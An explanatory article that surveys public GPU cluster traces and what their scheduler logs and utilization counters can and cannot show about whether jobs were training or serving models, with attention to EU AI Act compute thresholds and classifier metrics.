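# What public GPU cluster traces show about classifying machine-learning jobs

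## Cluster traces and the question a regulator would ask of them

A GPU cluster is a group of servers, joined by a fast network, that contain graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most machine learning runs. The hardware is expensive, so teams at a company or research centre usually share one cluster, and a program called the scheduler queues their work and assigns it to machines. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster at Alibaba in which 81 departments share 155,410 GPUs. Several operators have published logs from their schedulers and monitoring tools. These published logs, called traces, list the jobs that people ran over some weeks or months, with their times, the resources they requested and often measurements of the resources they used.

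Most traces don't record what a job was for. An entry may show that someone held 64 GPUs for nine days, but not whether those GPUs were training a language model, running a finished one for customers, or simulating the weather. Researchers have tried to infer a job's purpose from the rest of the record by building classifiers, which are programs that sort jobs into classes. Some laws now attach duties to AI models based on how much computation was used to train them, so regulators have a reason to care how well these classifiers work.

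### The life of a job

*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) covers 96,260 jobs from 75 days in late 2017 on Philly, a service on which Microsoft's product groups trained their models. It describes each stage of a job and the accompanying logs, which makes Philly convenient for following a single job.

A user submits a container, a software package with the training code and everything it needs to run, and states how many GPUs the job requires. Philly adds processor cores and memory in proportion to the GPU count. The scheduler's log now has the job's arrival time and GPU count. The job then joins its product group's queue. Each group has a quota of GPUs, but Philly lends unused GPUs to groups that want more. Once 90 percent of all GPUs are busy, Philly may preempt a running job, which means stopping it to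 give another group its share.

Queueing delay is the time between a job's submission and its start. A job may wait because its group has used up its quota, or because enough GPUs are free but they are spread across too many servers. Scattered GPUs accounted for about 80 percent of the waiting time in Philly. The scheduler tries to place a job's GPUs close together because data moves faster within a server than between servers, and faster within a rack than between racks. Once the scheduler places the job, the log records the start time and the GPUs assigned to it.

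While the job runs, a separate monitoring program records each server's processor, memory, network and GPU activity once a minute (every 20 seconds in Alibaba's newer system). These readings don't identify jobs, so Jeon and colleagues matched them with the scheduler's record of which GPUs each job held. The training code also prints its own messages, which sometimes include the loss, a measure of the model's error that training is meant to reduce. A falling loss would be excellent evidence that a job was training, but many users and frameworks never print it, and Jeon and colleagues could extract it for only about 2,500 jobs.

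The scheduler records a status when each job ends. In the Philly trace, 69.3 percent of jobs passed, users killed 13.5 percent, and 17.2 percent were still unsuccessful after a fixed number of retries.

Other clusters split a job more finely. *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) explains that a job on Alibaba's PAI platform consists of tasks with different roles, and that each task runs as one or more instances, each in its own container. A training job might have one task of ten workers that do the arithmetic and another of two servers that hold the model's parameters. The scheduler handles only the containers and has no information on whether the code inside is training a model or running one, so the PAI trace does not record it.

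### What training computes and inference does not

A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, most of them arranged in matrices that the program applies in layers. Inference, the use of a finished model, takes a forward pass, in which the input goes through the layers in sequence to produce an output. Training starts with the same forward pass, then compares the output with the desired one to compute the loss. Next, a backward pass works from the last layer to the first, computing the gradients, which are derivatives that show how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. An update then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One forward pass, one backward pass and one update make an iteration, and a training job may run millions of iterations.

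The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook that began at Google DeepMind, shows why using a single layer. A layer that is a matrix with $P$ rows and $M$ columns has $PM$ parameters. When $N$ tokens (words or pieces of words) pass through it, the forward pass is one matrix multiplication, which takes $NPM$ multiplications and about as many additions, or $2NPM$ floating-point operations (FLOP). The backward pass takes two multiplications of the same size, one to compute the gradient for the layer's own parameters and the other to compute the gradient passed to the preceding layer. The backward pass therefore takes $4NPM$ FLOP, and the whole iteration takes $6NPM$. This means that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, while inference takes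 about two.

The two-to-one ratio is a rule of thumb. In Epoch AI's *Backward-forward FLOP ratio*, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla give a range from 1:1 to 3:1. The first layer has no predecessor and skips the second multiplication, so a network with most of its computation in that layer has a ratio near 1:1. A batch is the set of examples that the model processes between two updates. When batches are small, the update takes a larger share of the computation and the ratio rises towards 3:1. In large models, the update takes almost none of the computation. Adam, a common update method, uses about 18 FLOP per parameter, once per batch. For a model of a billion parameters and a batch of a million tokens, that is $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP, against $6 \times 10^{15}$ for the two passes.

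None of this is enough to identify training directly from a trace. The factor of three applies per token, and the public traces do not list tokens. A popular service can perform more arithmetic in a day than a small training job. If training can be recognized in telemetry, it is more likely to be by how the work is organized. A training program has to keep intermediate results of the forward pass in memory until the backward pass has used them, and it repeats the same cycle for hours or weeks. Online inference, or serving, has to respond to users quickly, so its load rises and falls with demand. A query often takes less than a second, according to Gao, Hu and colleagues (2022) in *Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Datacenters*, and a recommendation service may have to answer within a tenth of a second.

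Two other kinds of job complicate the division between training and inference. Offline inference runs a finished model over a batch of data, for instance to evaluate the model or to generate new data. Because no user is waiting, it can keep GPUs steadily busy, much as training does. Development jobs are interactive sessions in which a programmer writes and debugs code, with long idle stretches and occasional short bursts of training. Li and colleagues treat both as separate types, alongside training and online inference. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, counts as training.

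### Why the GPUs of a job start together

The usual way to spread training over many GPUs is data parallelism, in which each worker holds a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. At the end of each iteration, all workers exchange gradients so that every copy makes the same update. If one worker is missing, the others have to wait for it. Gang scheduling addresses this by giving a job all its GPUs at once or none.

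*FfDL* (2019), a paper on IBM's deep-learning platform, gives an example of why a scheduler needs to place all of a job's workers together. Four machines have two GPUs each, and four jobs each need two workers with two GPUs per worker. The eight GPUs are enough to run two of the jobs while the other two queue. But a scheduler that places workers one at a time may give each job one worker, each on a separate machine. All eight GPUs are then taken, and no job can run because each is missing its second worker.

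Philly's scheduler collects GPUs for a job as they become free and holds them for two to three minutes. If it still doesn't have enough, it releases them and tries again two minutes later. After a certain number of failures, it accepts a more scattered placement. Weng and colleagues found that about 85 percent of task instances on PAI required gang scheduling, a fifth of them on more than 100 GPUs. Gang-scheduled tasks made up 79 percent of all GPU demand.

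A block of containers that start at the same moment is a sign of closely coupled work, but only weak evidence of training. Some large models do not fit on one server, so serving them also takes several machines working in step. A training job also may not start all its containers at once, because some schedulers support elastic training, in which a job starts with the GPUs available and gains or loses some as it runs.

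### From idle GPUs to rules on training

Operators released their traces because idle hardware was costing them money and they wanted outside help. In Philly, GPUs that jobs already held were busy only about 52 percent of the time, and that figure overstates their use because the counter registered a GPU as busy when any part of it was working. On PAI, the median task instance used about 4 percent of one GPU's computing units. Some of the waste arises before a job starts, because a two-GPU task on an eight-GPU server leaves six GPUs that a job needing a whole server can't use. Li and colleagues note that at Alibaba's scale, changing utilization by one percentage point has a substantial effect. All three groups offered their data for research on scheduling and cluster management.

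The public traces mostly contain what a scheduling researcher needs, such as arrival times, GPU counts and durations, and a scheduler does not need to know what a model is for. The traces were not meant for policing users, with one partial exception. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) lists identifying policy violations among its goals, alongside better scheduling, energy use and failure prediction.

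The second use comes from the European Union's AI Act, under which training compute helps to decide which duties a developer has. The European Commission's guidelines, as explained in its *General FAQ*, use $10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as an indication that a model is "general-purpose". Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and hence systemic risk, though the developer may contest this, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Developers of such models must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe. An authority that does not want to rely on the developer's word needs another way to learn what the developer's GPUs were doing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist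 and colleagues (2024) suggest that cloud companies could classify their customers' jobs and use published traces to develop the methods.

The higher threshold applies to the cumulative compute behind a model, but a trace lists individual jobs. Developers save the state of a training run at intervals and can resume it later as a new job, so a single model above the threshold might appear in a trace as many smaller jobs.

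What the authority wants to know also breaks up into several questions, and each needs its own evidence:

- Is the job AI at all? GPUs also run graphics and scientific simulations.
- Is it training a model or serving one?
- What kind of model is it, for example a language model, an image classifier or a recommender?
- How large is the model, and how many FLOP did its training take?

A result on one of these questions is easy to mistake for a result on another. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) supplies labelled jobs for testing classifiers, all of them AI training jobs. A high score there is evidence that a classifier can identify the kind of model, but not that it can tell training from serving, because the dataset has no serving jobs. The question of size can be partly answered even when the others can't. Multiplying the number of GPUs by their peak speed and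 the hours of use gives an upper limit on the FLOP a customer can have spent on any one job, whatever its type.

### How to count a classifier's mistakes

Suppose that a cluster ran 100 jobs, of which 20 were training, and that a classifier flagged 24 as training. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Anything else | 8 | 72 | 80 |
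| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all jobs that the classifier got right, which is 16 plus 72 out of 100, or 88 percent. Precision is the share of flagged jobs that were training jobs, 16 of 24, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of training jobs that the classifier flagged, 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of non-training jobs that it wrongly flagged, 8 of 80, or 10 percent. The base rate is the share of all jobs that are training jobs, here 20 percent, and does not depend on the classifier.

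Papers quote accuracy most readily, but it can mislead badly. A program that never flagged anything would be 80 percent accurate on these jobs, with a recall of zero. Precision depends on the base rate. If the cluster ran many more jobs of other kinds and the classifier still flagged a tenth of them, precision would fall even though recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same. Base rates vary so much between clusters that a precision measured on one does not carry over to another. Philly ran only training jobs, whereas training made up 19.5 percent of the workload in Alibaba's ASI cluster.

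All these figures weight every job equally, but jobs use very different amounts of GPU time. Users killed 13.5 percent of Philly jobs, and those jobs had consumed 37.7 percent of the GPU time. In the table, recall is 80 percent whether the four missed jobs were ten-minute tests or the four largest training runs on the cluster. That difference is decisive under a rule that counts FLOP, and recall weighted by GPU time would reveal it.

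## Choosing a trace: what each public dataset records and leaves out

The trace determines which of the regulator's questions a classifier can be trained or tested on. There are six main candidates. Microsoft released Philly, Alibaba released PAI and ASI, and MIT released the Supercloud dataset. Helios comes from SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for computer vision, and Acme comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that develops language models.

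| Trace | Period | GPUs | GPU models | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft) | August to December 2017 | 2,490 | Unnamed, with 12 or 24 GB of memory | 117,325 |
| PAI (Alibaba) | July and August 2020 | 6,742 | NVIDIA T4, P100, V100 and older | 1.2 million tasks |
| Helios (SenseTime) | April to September 2020 | 6,416 | NVIDIA 1080 Ti and V100 | 3.36 million, of which 1.58 million used GPUs |
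| MIT Supercloud | Six months by August 2021, later extended | 448 | NVIDIA V100 | Over 1 million |
| Acme (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | March to August 2023 | 4,704 | NVIDIA A100 | 880,740, of which 470,497 used GPUs |
| ASI (Alibaba) | Six months, 2025 | 155,410 | Seven NVIDIA models, five from other vendors | 14 million |

For classification, the contents matter more than the size.

| Trace | What ran on the cluster | Recorded purpose of a job | GPU telemetry |
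|---|---|---|---|
| Philly | Training only | None | Utilization of each GPU |
| PAI | Training and inference | Application name, for some jobs | GPU and GPU-memory use of each instance |
| Helios | Mostly training, some inference and data preparation | None | None |
| MIT Supercloud | AI research and scientific computing | Name of the model, for 3,430 jobs | Utilization, memory, temperature and power of each job's GPUs |
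| Acme | Language-model development, no serving | Stage of development | SM activity, memory and power, by server |
| ASI | Development, training, online and offline inference | Job type and model type | SM utilization and GPU memory of each task |

The job counts are hard to compare, and published papers disagree about them. Jeon and colleagues analysed 96,260 Philly jobs from 75 days, but the public release, Microsoft Research's *philly-traces*, covers a longer period and has 117,325. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2021), who introduced Helios in *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters*, used 103,467, leaving out the first two months of the release because they found them sparse and unlike the rest. They also noticed that Philly counts all the retries of a failed job as one job. Its longest job took about 60 days over three attempts, of which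 the successful attempt took about 25. When they counted every attempt separately, the average duration fell from 28,329 seconds to 17,398.

Later papers report 1.26 million "jobs" for PAI, but they almost certainly counted tasks, since the figure is so close to the 1.2 million tasks in Weng and colleagues. Li, Samsi and colleagues (2024) state in *Interpretable Analysis of Production GPU Clusters Monitoring Data via Association Rule Mining* that they treat each PAI task as a job, and they count 850,000. They also count only 98,000 jobs on MIT Supercloud over eight months, probably because they left out jobs that used no GPU.

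Acme has a more serious discrepancy. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes about 1.09 million jobs, but the released files, Shanghai AI Lab's *AcmeTrace*, contain 880,740. Both totals include about 410,000 jobs that used no GPU, so the roughly 213,000 missing entries must be GPU jobs. That is nearly a third of the GPU jobs in the paper, so its percentages may not hold in the files.

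### Matching telemetry to jobs

A classifier learns from examples that pair a job's telemetry with its correct label. Philly has good telemetry. Its job log records which server and GPUs each attempt held, so a researcher can match jobs to the utilization readings, as Jeon and colleagues did. Other files give each server's processor load and free memory. Jeon and colleagues also had the jobs' printed output and network readings, but Microsoft Research lists neither among the five released files.

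The release also omits the GPU models, so any FLOP estimate from Philly requires guessing the hardware. To estimate power and computing speed, programmers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) assumed that Philly's two-GPU servers held P100s and its eight-GPU servers held P40s, because Microsoft was using such hardware around 2017.

Philly ran only training jobs, so its trace can't be used to train a classifier to tell training from serving. A program that always answered "training" would be right about every job. The trace is more useful for testing a classifier built elsewhere, because the share of Philly jobs the classifier labels as serving is the share of training jobs it misses. The test can't give a false-positive rate, since the trace has no serving jobs that could be mistaken for training. The result also applies to an older, smaller kind of training. Most Philly jobs trained convolutional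 or recurrent networks, the standard designs before the transformer architecture behind today's language models, and Weng and colleagues note that more than 82 percent ran on a single GPU.

Acme has the opposite problem. Its job table gives every job's type, such as pre-training or evaluation, along with the user, GPU count, times and final status. But the telemetry files have one column per server, and the job table gives only the number of servers each job used, not which ones, so readings generally can't be matched to jobs. The largest jobs may be an exception. A job on 2,048 GPUs takes up 256 servers, and Acme's two clusters, Seren and Kalos, have 286 and 302, so most of a cluster's readings while such a job ran would come from that job.

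Helios consists of scheduler logs and a daily record of how SenseTime divided each cluster among its teams. It has no telemetry. The jobs include training, inference, data preparation and the compression of finished models. Some use 2,048 GPUs, and about half use none. The trace doesn't label jobs by type, so a classifier's predictions can't be checked against it. It suits work that needs only scheduling data, such as studying how job sizes and durations vary between teams.

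### Traces that mix training with other work

PAI was the first of these traces to contain both training and inference in quantity, with measured GPU use for each instance, but it doesn't label which is which. Weng and colleagues examined some workloads by hand and added application names such as "click-through rate prediction", which means estimating whether a user will click on an advertisement. Such a name narrows down the kind of model but doesn't separate training from inference, because a company both trains and serves its click-through models. In 2022 Alibaba added mini-batch times for distributed training jobs to the release, *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020* (2021). A mini-batch time is how long a job takes for one iteration, so a job that has one was presumably training.

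PAI is also less varied than its size suggests. Its 7.5 million instances came from about 1,300 users, and the most active 5 percent of users submitted 77 percent of the instances. About 65 percent of tasks ran at least five times in the two months. Randomly splitting the trace into training and test data will therefore put near-copies of the same task in both sets.

MIT Supercloud consists of two datasets. The larger one logs whatever researchers ran on a university cluster, including scientific computing, so it is relevant to whether a job is AI at all. Samsi and colleagues compare it with another source for that question, a dataset of 10.5 million jobs from Blue Waters, a former supercomputer at the University of Illinois, with GPU readings every minute over 80 months. The smaller Supercloud dataset, about 2 GB out of more than 2 TB, contains labelled jobs, and its makers ran known models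 specifically to create it.

Those models limit what the labelled set can show. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* lists 3,430 jobs by model. Of these, 1,431 trained U-Net, a network for marking out regions of an image, and about 1,500 trained the image networks VGG, Inception or ResNet. Another 361 trained the language model BERT or its smaller version DistilBERT, and about 130 trained networks for graph-structured data such as molecules. None trained a model that generates text. The set is suited to little beyond comparing methods for recognizing network designs on one type of GPU.

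ASI comes closest to providing the data needed to classify jobs as training or serving. Li and colleagues describe a record for each job that includes its type, model type, priority, requested hardware and resource use down to individual instances. Online inference makes up 54.6 percent of the workload, offline inference 21.6 percent, training 19.5 percent and development 3.4 percent. Users supply the job and model types. Alibaba "sanitized" the trace before release, and given the Philly and Acme examples, it would be sensible to check that a field described in the paper is in the files before planning a study around it.

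Some of ASI's fields, such as priority, make classification look easier than it would be elsewhere. High-priority jobs have guaranteed resources, while low-priority jobs are cheaper but can lose their GPUs at any moment. In the trace, 98.6 percent of offline inference ran at low priority, against 0.4 percent of online inference and 5.9 percent of training. A classifier could use the priority field alone to separate offline from online inference almost perfectly, but it would be relying on Alibaba's pricing, which other clusters may not share.

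A classifier can also confuse the kind of model with the kind of job. Generative models account for 71 percent of training and 98 percent of offline inference in ASI, but recommendation models make up 63 percent of online inference. A classifier might label a job "serving" because it resembles a recommender, then fail at a company that serves chatbots. Hardware can cause similar errors, because over 99 percent of jobs request a specific type of GPU, and the H800, one of the most powerful NVIDIA chips in the cluster, runs almost only generative models. A fair test would compare training and serving jobs that use the same kind of model on the same kind of GPU.

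ASI's hardware is also unusual for a public trace. At least 59 percent of its GPUs come from vendors other than NVIDIA, and Li and colleagues identify them only by labels such as XPU-A. Anyone outside Alibaba would have difficulty reproducing a result from those chips.

### Newer and more specialised releases

Among the smaller traces, Alibaba Cloud's *alibaba lingjun dataset 2023* covers two weeks of August 2023 on a training cluster of more than 800 servers. It records the model behind each job, such as ResNet, GPT or Llama, and its selection of models is much more current than MIT's. Another trace from 2023, with over 6,200 GPUs, describes jobs mainly by the resources they requested. Alibaba used it to simulate ways of packing jobs onto machines.

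Two other traces cover parts of production that Philly and Acme lack. *Alibaba GPU Cluster Dataset 2025 Analysis*, by the GitHub user sultanul-ovi, describes a trace of only deployed recommendation models, which records the resources reserved for each instance and its start and stop times. *GPU Cluster Spot Resource Dataset Analysis* describes a trace of 466,867 jobs from 119 organizations or departments on 4,278 servers, divided into high-priority jobs and spot jobs, which are cheaper but can lose their GPUs.

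Building a classifier from a serving-only trace combined with a training-only trace, such as Philly, would probably give badly misleading results. The two traces would differ in operator, year, hardware and monitoring software as well as in the work, and the classifier could separate them perfectly by detecting any of those other differences. Training and serving jobs need to come from the same cluster over the same period. Among the traces in the tables, only ASI provides such data with labels.

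*Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces Mars, a trace of language-model development that records each job's metrics, source code and printed logs. Source code is about the best possible evidence of what a job was for. But Mars comes from a single in-house cluster, and the paper's purpose was to improve scheduling, so the trace is more promising as a source of reliable labels than as a sample of what AI companies run.

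### Logs of requests to language models

GPU cluster traces are easy to confuse with request traces, which are often cited alongside them and record the requests that users sent to a running model. Examples are Microsoft's Azure LLM inference trace from 2023 and BurstGPT, a log of traffic to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A typical row has the time of the request and the number of tokens in the prompt and the reply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (2026) cites both datasets, and Li and colleagues mention a third, ServeGen.

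These logs show how demand for a chatbot rises and falls and how long its replies tend to be. They also contain token counts, which cluster traces lack, so if the model's size is known, the service's computation can be estimated at two FLOP per parameter per token. But they have no GPU readings, and every row is inference, so a classifier that works from hardware data can't learn from them directly.

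A researcher could still use these logs indirectly by running an openly available model on a few GPUs, sending it requests with the timing and lengths recorded in one of the logs, and collecting the telemetry. This would produce data known to come from serving, with a realistic pattern of demand. However, the readings would depend on the researcher's choice of serving software and number of machines as much as on the users.

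### The largest training runs

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage in making a language model, in which it learns from a very large body of general text. A regulator would most want to find the pre-training runs of the largest models, but ASI, the biggest public trace, does not include them because companies usually do them on separate clusters with the newest hardware.

By a rough calculation, the largest generative-AI job in ASI reached less than a third of the AI Act's higher compute threshold. The job used more than 2,000 high-end GPUs at once and over 800,000 GPU-hours in total. An H800 can perform at most about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so if the job ran on H800s at full speed throughout, it came to about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Real jobs run well below full speed, so the true figure is probably lower. Li and colleagues point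 to two papers on training with tens of thousands of GPUs, MegaScale and ByteRobust, but both study how to keep such runs stable.

Acme is a partial exception, because its owners pre-trained language models of 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters on the clusters they logged. The median job on either cluster lasted two minutes. In Kalos, the newer cluster, evaluations, which are short tests of a partly trained model, made up 92.9 percent of jobs but used 0.8 percent of the GPU time. Pre-training made up 3.2 percent of jobs and used 94.0 percent of the GPU time. A classifier that never reported pre-training on Kalos would be right for about 97 percent of jobs but would miss nearly all of the computation.

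Job size separates pre-training from evaluation well in Acme. Pre-training jobs often used more than 100 GPUs, while evaluations typically used fewer than four. Classifying by size alone would still produce errors, since Hu, Ye and colleagues found that debugging jobs came in a wide range of sizes. Duration is a weaker sign than one might expect. Pre-training jobs ran longest, but their median duration was within a factor of ten of the others, and fewer than 5 percent of jobs lasted more than a day.

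Large training runs kept failing. Hu, Ye and colleagues recorded 54 failures of the links between GPUs inside a server. The affected jobs used 800 GPUs on average and had been running for about 14 hours. After each failure, engineers restarted from the last saved copy of the model. An early model of 104 billion parameters lost a good deal of progress this way. A month later the team trained one of 123 billion parameters, saved it more often and lost less. Because of the restarts, each of these models appears in the trace as a series of separate jobs, and the job table has no field showing which jobs trained the same model.

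The same paper also examines the 123-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs under two versions of the laboratory's training software. The model, hardware and batch size were the same for both. The newer version, which spread the model's parameters over groups of 64 GPUs, ran about 16 percent faster, with higher peaks of SM utilization and shorter idle gaps. A classifier that had learned to identify pre-training by the older pattern might not recognize it in the newer one.

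Acme's few hundred pre-training jobs in Kalos are therefore much less varied than their number suggests. They come from a handful of models of one general design, trained by one laboratory with its own software on one type of GPU. At an A100's peak of $3.12 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second, 2,048 GPUs would pass the European Commission's $10^{23}$ FLOP mark for general-purpose models in about two days, but it is very unlikely that any model trained in Kalos during the six months of the trace crossed the law's $10^{25}$ threshold. The whole cluster, running at peak speed for all six months, would have reached only $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and median SM activity was about 40 percent.

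## Reading the measurements: what utilization counters show and miss

Median SM activity was about 40 percent on Acme's clusters, and mean GPU utilization was about 52 percent in Philly. These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different counters, and the same GPU could read 100 percent on one and 1 percent on the other. Before classifying jobs from telemetry, a researcher has to find out which counter the operator read, how often, and what else was running on the same hardware.

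### What each counter measures

A program uses a GPU by launching kernels, routines that run in parallel on the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs). The *nvmlUtilization_t* page of NVIDIA's NVML library manual defines GPU utilization as the percentage of the last sample period in which one or more kernels were running, so a tiny kernel counts as much as one that uses every SM. Philly's 52 percent is this kind of measurement, which Jeon and colleagues call an upper bound on the actual use of the SMs.

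SM activity is the share of time in which an SM held at least one warp (a group of threads that run together), averaged over all the SMs. On an A100, which has 108 SMs, a kernel that kept only one SM continuously occupied would produce a GPU utilization of 100 percent but an SM activity of just under 1 percent. SM activity can still overstate the work, because a warp waiting for data from memory counts as active. This definition and several below come from *Profiling*, part of NVIDIA's documentation for DCGM, its data-centre monitoring tool.

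| Counter | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilization | Share of time in which any kernel was running | How many SMs the kernel used |
| SM activity | Share of time in which SMs held work, averaged over all SMs | Whether they were computing or waiting |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the units for matrix multiplication were active | Whether a few SMs worked throughout or all of them worked briefly |
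| Memory utilization | Share of time in which the GPU was reading or writing its memory | How much data the memory held |
| Memory used | Amount of memory that programs held | Whether they were using it or had only reserved it |
| NVLink and PCIe traffic | Bytes per second over the GPU's links to other hardware | Whether data moved steadily or in bursts |
| Power | Watts drawn by the whole board | Which components drew them |

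Using two counters together can distinguish workloads that look the same on one. An SM activity of 20 percent may come from a kernel that occupied a fifth of the SMs all the time, or from one that occupied all of them a fifth of the time. GPU utilization would be 100 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second.

SM utilization and GPU utilization are hard to compare directly because SM counters count clock cycles, while GPU utilization measures time. An idle GPU may slow its clock, so idle periods contribute few cycles and the SM figure comes out too high, sometimes higher than GPU utilization. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with 30 percent SM utilization and 60 percent GPU utilization. After correcting for clock speed, the share of SMs active while kernels ran is 44 percent, rather than the 50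 percent given by dividing one figure by the other. In the paper's tests, this processing cut the average gap between the results and a detailed profiler's values from 28 percentage points to about 2.

The field names in the traces are a poor guide to which counter the fields hold. Samsi and colleagues refer to "SM utilization" in the MIT Supercloud data, but they collected it with nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line monitoring tool, and the released field is called `utilization_gpu_pct`, so it is almost certainly the coarser measure. ASI also reports SM utilization, which Li and colleagues collected through GPU drivers and interfaces such as NVML. According to Wassermann and colleagues, NVML has offered a true SM measure only since October 2022, and only on NVIDIA's Hopper generation and later. ASI's A10 and A100 GPUs predate Hopper, so their figures are either from another tool or the coarser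 measure. The Acme readings come from DCGM.

DCGM's finer counters also have drawbacks. Reading them requires administrator rights, and some GPUs can't collect certain pairs at the same time. On a V100, DCGM has to alternate between measuring SM activity and tensor activity, and if the operator samples too fast, it returns zeros that a researcher could easily mistake for idle hardware.

### Power and network traffic

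Power is a better indicator of how much of a chip was working than ordinary GPU utilization. Wassermann and colleagues monitored 208 H100s for four weeks, recording values once a minute. Power had a correlation of 0.95 with SM utilization (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation), but only 0.79 with the GPU utilization from nvidia-smi. They derived power from a counter that adds up energy continuously, so the power values include all the energy used between readings.

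The power readings that most monitoring tools take from nvidia-smi are less dependable. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs with a program that switched between high and low load. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power during only a quarter of the running time. In one test on an A100, readings for the same kernel ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which part of the run the sensor measured. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), the readings also update only about ten times a second, however often the monitoring software polls them. These errors should mostly cancel out over a long, irregular job, but a job whose load rises and falls at close to the sensor's sampling rate could give misleading readings throughout.

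Extra counters may also repeat much of the same information. When Samsi and colleagues averaged the readings of each MIT job, they found that jobs with high GPU utilization also tended to have high power draw, memory utilization, GPU temperature and memory temperature. These five averages therefore give a classifier far fewer than five independent clues. The amount of memory used showed little correlation with the others, so it probably adds more new information.

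Network traffic would be useful for classifying jobs, since workers in distributed training exchange gradients at every iteration, but the public traces contain little of it. MIT's trace records the width of the PCIe link, which was the same for all jobs, but not the traffic over it. ASI's network measurements are for whole servers, which may run several types of job. Weng and colleagues write that the PAI trace does not log network output, but the documentation for the release, *cluster-trace-gpu-v2020*, lists both input and output for each instance. Both are averages over the instance's lifetime, so they can't show whether data moved in regular bursts.

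### Two jobs with the same average

Suppose two jobs each have an average GPU utilization of 50 percent. The first runs kernels for half of every second. The second keeps its GPU fully busy for 30 seconds, leaves it idle for 30 seconds and repeats. The readings depend on how long a period the monitoring software averages over.

| Averaging period | Steady job | Alternating job |
|---|---|---|
| Whole job | 50 | 50 |
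| 1 minute | 50, 50, 50 ... | 50, 50, 50 ... |
| 20 seconds | 50, 50, 50 ... | 100, 50, 0 ... |
| 15 seconds | 50, 50, 50 ... | 100, 100, 0, 0 ... |
| 1 second | 50, 50, 50 ... | Thirty readings of 100, then thirty of 0 |

One-minute averages make the two jobs look identical, and no later analysis of those averages can separate them. Even the steady job looks steady only at intervals of a second or longer, and its utilization would also alternate if it were measured every tenth of a second.

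The table applies only if each reading averages over the whole period, which is often untrue. NVML's utilization figure covers at most the last second, so a monitoring program that reads it once a minute records snapshots. For the alternating job, those snapshots would be all 100 or all 0, depending on when the program started. Jeon and colleagues call Philly's per-minute values aggregate counters, which leaves it unclear whether they are true averages. Snapshots seem to lose information in practice. In Wassermann and colleagues' data, a continuously counted version of GPU utilization correlated with power at 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the sampled version, although the sampled version also lost precision from rounding to whole percentages.

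The public version of the 2020 PAI trace doesn't show how an instance's GPU use changed over time. Alibaba collected measurements every 15 seconds, but the public table has one row per instance, with GPU use averaged over the instance's lifetime. The table gives maxima only for memory, so readers can't tell whether an instance that averaged 10 percent ever used its GPU fully. The server measurements that accompany each instance are also lifetime averages. For ASI, Li and colleagues don't specify whether the public files keep the full series of 20-second readings.

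Averaging utilization over a job's GPUs loses information in a similar way. A four-GPU job at 50 percent may have four half-busy GPUs, or two busy ones and two that the user reserved but left idle. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) therefore separately measures how evenly a job loads its GPUs and how steadily it uses each one.

Averages over groups of jobs can also mislead. Among MIT jobs on four or more GPUs, about half had utilization near zero and the other half were above 80 percent, so hardly any jobs would be close to the mean. Samsi and colleagues think the low-utilization jobs were mostly development and debugging, and the high-utilization jobs were mature work.

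### The same model in different placements

A classifier that relies on utilization works only if a given kind of job produces roughly the same reading each time. Jeon and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on two P100 GPUs in four placements.

| Placement | GPU utilization (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Both GPUs in one server | 57.7 | 114.8 |
| One GPU in each of two servers | 49.6 | 98.0 |
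| Two servers, each with a neighbouring job | 37.5 | 75.6 |
| Two servers, with two neighbouring jobs that also used the network | 36.5 | 74.1 |

No other job used these two GPUs in any of the tests. Neighbouring jobs slowed the job by competing for the connections inside the server and, in the last test, for the network between servers. The user's settings also affected utilization. On a single server, doubling the batch size from 32 images to 64 raised utilization from 57.7 to 71.1 percent.

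In all four placements, the job processed about two images per second for each percentage point of utilization. The GPUs were evidently busy for about the same time per image, and the poorer placements added only waiting time. If that holds for other models, utilization multiplied by duration would be a more stable feature than utilization alone for jobs with a fixed amount of work.

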